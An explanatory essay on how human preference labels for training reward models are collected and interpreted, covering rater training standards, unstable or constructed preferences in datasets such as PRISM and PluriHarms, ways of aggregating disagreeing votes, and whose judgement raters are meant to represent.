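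This answer may not satisfy a critic, given the researchers' own survey. After the spaceship task, people trained in partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.8 out of 7, yet 86% of their answers followed it. People trained in regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.6, but only 73% of their answers followed it. How easy a rule was to calculate seems to have affected people's answers more than whether they agreed with it. The experiments also couldn't test whether training changes people's own values, because the researchers had supplied the values as points.

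The two positions are easier to tell apart when the taught rule is a poor guide. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second it carries a jar and 50 points if the jar breaks. In clip A, the robot takes three seconds and leaves the jar near the edge of the shelf. In clip B, it takes six seconds and puts the jar safely at the back. A jar near the edge has a 20% chance of falling later, an expected loss of 10 points, but both clips end before anything can fall.

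| | Clip A (near the edge) | Clip B (at the back) | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −3 | −6 | 5% |
| Score including the expected breakage | −13 | −6 | 99.9% |

A worker trained to use the score so far will nearly always choose A. The worker still thinks that breaking a jar loses 50 points, so the researchers are right that the underlying values haven't changed. Software based on partial return also interprets the choice correctly, as a sign that three seconds of carrying is better than six. If other clips show jars falling and breaking, the software can learn this penalty separately. A robot that can predict which jars will fall will then put them at the back.

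But if no clip shows a jar falling, the labels contain nothing about breakage, and the robot learns to leave jars near the edge. An untrained worker would probably have chosen B. Software that assumes partial return would have inferred the wrong reason for that choice, perhaps that the back of the shelf is valuable in itself, but the robot would still have put the jar in the right place. In this case, training the worker makes the label easier to interpret but removes the warning the worker could have given.

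Training workers to judge by regret would preserve the warning in this example, provided they can estimate the risk of a fall. If workers are trained to judge by partial return, the designer has to make sure that the clips show every consequence that matters and that the robot can predict those consequences in new situations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different standards, because each can reveal something the other misses. One set would show that faster carrying is better, and the other that the edge of the shelf is a bad place for a jar. The software would need to record which question each worker answered, because the same pair of clips would have opposite labels in the two sets.

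## Whether a label records a preference

In the van experiments, the researchers supplied the values as points. A rater who compares two chatbot answers has no such points and may have no opinion about which answer is better. The interface requires a click anyway, and the software turns that click into a label whether or not the rater has a preference.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the usual case for training on these labels into three premises: the rater has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining labels from raters who disagree recovers a common signal. Most earlier criticism concerned the third premise, but combining labels can reveal a shared preference only if the labels contain preferences.

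### Whether the rater has a preference

Survey researchers have doubted that answers reflect existing opinions since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Someone can also form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. This constructed preference is real at that moment, but a different wording may bring up other considerations and produce a different choice.

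Ghafouri and colleagues add two more classes. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misread it. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if the rater hasn't fully settled on a view. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers.

| Class | What the rater scored | Scores from the same rater | Suggested treatment |
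|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Use for training |

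To tell the classes apart, a designer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different scores for a repeated question as a sign of a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference. A choice that changes with the order suggests the rater isn't reading carefully. These signs overlap, so the researchers also considered the content.

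Researchers found 683 pairs of similar items in the PRISM dataset that had been scored by the same person. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. In 71 of those pairs, the prompt or the chatbot's answer wasn't identical, so different scores may have been fair. Only 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, answer and chatbot. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine.

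Those figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because they cover only ratings that had already failed the test. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. Some people do dislike cheerful chatbots, but that dislike wouldn't explain scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting.

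The second dataset comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs:

| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
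|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to look for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. About as many people were inconsistent about the app as about the reactor, but with the app their differences almost cancelled out in the average. With the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the first reactor prompt arguably sounds more reckless because it mentions ignoring alarms.

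### A weak preference or none at all

The logistic preference model already allows for inconsistent choices. If a rater picks answer A in 75% of contexts, the model can represent this as a weak preference for A, and training on it is reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. But they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from choices that depend on the answers' wording or order.

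In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 59% of the comparisons where their first preference had been slight. Leaving ties aside, 68% is the expected result if everyone picks their preferred answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but also if people have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and guess in the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because all three answers would match 52% of the time under both. With four answers, the expected rates of a complete match differ only slightly, at 41% and 44%.

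This ambiguity may not matter much for training, because guesses average out with enough labels, like other random mistakes. But choices that follow the wording, as with the reactor prompts, don't average out.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms has a direction. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

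inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across prompts picked at random. The researchers interpret this as a weak or absent preference. When they split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

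These 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. The paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to add together two results from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Only the first result measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. It amounts to 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a safety dataset.

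The ratio may make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so scores within a theme should vary. A rater who scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how serious they are, and uses the same range for every other theme, gets a ratio of about 1. Another rater who gives every prompt about children 95 and every prompt about finance 20 gets a ratio of 0. The second rater counts as more consistent but has ignored most of the differences between prompts. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect how people use the scale. The reactor prompts are better evidence of bias in a particular direction, but they are only one pair.

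Repeating questions avoids this problem and isn't expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings. They haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight produces a better reward model.

### Whether the task captures the preference

A rater with a firm preference can still give an answer that misrepresents it. The layout and wording of the question can shift the choice. Sustained strain might too, though nobody has tested whether it does. The rater may also understand the question differently from the designer. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three would pass every consistency test, because each applies the same meaning every time.

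How a designer should handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If raters want different things from a chatbot, the designer might train it to adapt to each user. If they want the same thing but read "helpful" differently, the designer should rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and using statistical tests to find items that groups understand differently. Asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity would also leave less room for interpretation.

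### What happens to disagreement

The third premise is that raters' votes reflect the same underlying preference, so a majority vote removes individual mistakes. Suppose five raters compare answers A and B, and three prefer A. The designer can take the majority's choice, discard the pair because the raters disagreed, or keep all five votes.

| Votes for A and B | Majority label | Label if only unanimous pairs count | Label that keeps the votes |
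|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 and 2 | (1, 0) | None | (0.6, 0.4) |

A majority vote gives a 3–2 result the same label as a unanimous one, so the software treats the narrow result as certain. Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B, which predicts that 88% of raters will choose A. If the raters then choose A by 3–2, the majority label sets the target at 100%, and training widens the gap. A label that records the vote split sets the target at 60%, and training narrows the gap towards 0.41 points.

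Adding raters to a majority vote can further hide disagreement among them. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five raters will choose it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. That is useful if the other 40% are mistaken, but if they have different tastes, the extra raters make the label even less likely to reflect them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends publishing each rater's label, so that reward models can represent disagreement.

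Even a label that reflects how the votes were split can be ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie become 0.7. A result of 0.5 could mean that the annotators were indifferent or that they were sharply divided, as with the ties that ResponseRank discards.

Later training can also remove the disagreement that these labels preserve, because it can magnify a small reward gap, as with the validating answers discussed earlier. In the ideal case, with the same penalty for changing the model (λ = 0.1), a gap of 0.41 turns even odds into about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A 98% of the time. It would match the raters' 60% only if λ were 1. A designer who wants the chatbot to reflect a divided public has to plan for this stage too.

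Disputed pairs may be worth discarding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues, such as text formatting. But discarding them would leave a reward model with little evidence about the subjects raters often disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these include length, format, matters of taste, and when and how a chatbot should refuse a request.

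How much the choice of raters matters depends on how the labels are used. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers in it. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels gave the same ranking of the six language models, because most of the differences cancelled out.

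Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing. Jha also suspects that reward models are affected, since they train on individual labels, but didn't train any to test this. Expertise can't explain all of the 9.2%, because two pairs of crowd workers would also sometimes pick opposite winners.

A forced choice can also discard an answer that nobody objects to. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one accepted response. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia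 in 1963.

Chua and colleagues think the extra responses reflect different cultural and historical perspectives. The 79% doesn't establish this, because about 80% of prompts would have met the same threshold if each participant had accepted responses at random at the overall rate of 65%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some describe distinct local perspectives.

### Whose judgement the label should record

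Whether to outvote, remove or keep a dissenting rater depends on why the designer asked for ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

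Suppose five workers judge whether a robot may pass half a metre from a person, and one of them objects.

| Purpose of the label | What the objection could be | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the safety manager's judgement | A wrong guess about what the manager would decide | Correct the label, and replace the worker if this happens often |
| Find out whether half a metre is safe | A mistake, or knowledge that the others lack | Check the worker's expertise before taking a majority vote |
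| Find out what workers think | One worker's view | Record that 80% approve |
| Let the workers decide | A vote against | Count it, and keep the worker on the panel even if the majority wins |

These purposes also affect how much it matters whether a label records a preference. A worker who extends the manager's judgement should set their own preference aside, and one who gives evidence about safety needs to be accurate. Labels are meant to record the worker's own view only in the last two rows. Even then, an unstable answer isn't always a reason to exclude someone. Elections, for example, count the votes of people who might choose differently a week later.

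InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases. When they hired raters, they compared applicants' rankings with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. That cutoff makes sense for raters who are there to apply the researchers' standards, but in a study of what the public wants, it would have excluded some of the people the researchers most needed to hear from.

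Coyne finds some inconsistency even here. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests it wanted their knowledge as well as their agreement. In a 2022 project, Anthropic instead let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. It is hard to tell which approach developers use now, because major developers almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

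Researchers still remove people whose judgments differ from the rest. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare answers to provide a reference for testing AI judges. It excluded one person, whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, while the five agreed with each other at 0.56. It kept every individual answer from those five to preserve their disagreements. If the reference was meant to show the range of human opinion, the sixth person's answers belonged in it too. Removing them would be easier to justify if that person had failed a separate attention test.

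The authority model is the hardest to apply to paid raters. A company chooses them, writes their instructions and can dismiss them, so it isn't obvious that they have any authority over the company. Coyne replies that organizations can create independent bodies and agree to be bound by their decisions. But the raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company would have to accept decisions it disliked. Coyne warns that if a company selects raters who agree with it and then claims to follow them, it can appear to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

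Coyne recommends separate procedures for judging different qualities. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone themselves, ask experts about a medicine's dose, survey a community about what it finds offensive, and let a representative panel decide how to handle political controversies. These judgements can still conflict in a single answer, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

### Raters' discretion under written principles

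A company that wants raters to extend its judgement usually gives them written principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that raters still have to interpret these principles, because a general principle rarely settles which facts matter in a particular case or how to weigh it against other principles. If a user has a headache, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" follows a principle of referring people to experts.

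Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room this leaves. For pairs of answers from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU), they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer each of 21 principles favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, which they call consensus, or no principle favoured either answer.

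When there was a consensus among the principles, human raters chose against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic's raters worked from their own sense of harm and had never seen these principles. A "consensus" could also be a single principle, and the rater may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o could also have misjudged which response a principle favoured.

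Raters' choices in the pairs where principles conflict show which principles they put first. In Anthropic's dataset, they tended to favor avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty over being helpful or obedient, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm, though no principle won every time. Reward models trained on the labels ranked the principles similarly, reversing the raters' order for 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. Two small language models trained with those reward models reversed the order for 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than before the training, so the training had not brought their priorities closer to the raters'.

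A judge who has to weigh conflicting principles normally gives reasons, which other people can review. A preference label doesn't include reasons, so two raters who chose the same answer for opposite reasons look identical in the data. Razeghi suggests recording why one principle took priority over another. This would take raters longer, but a designer could then distinguish between a rater who misread the policy and one who found a case it didn't cover.
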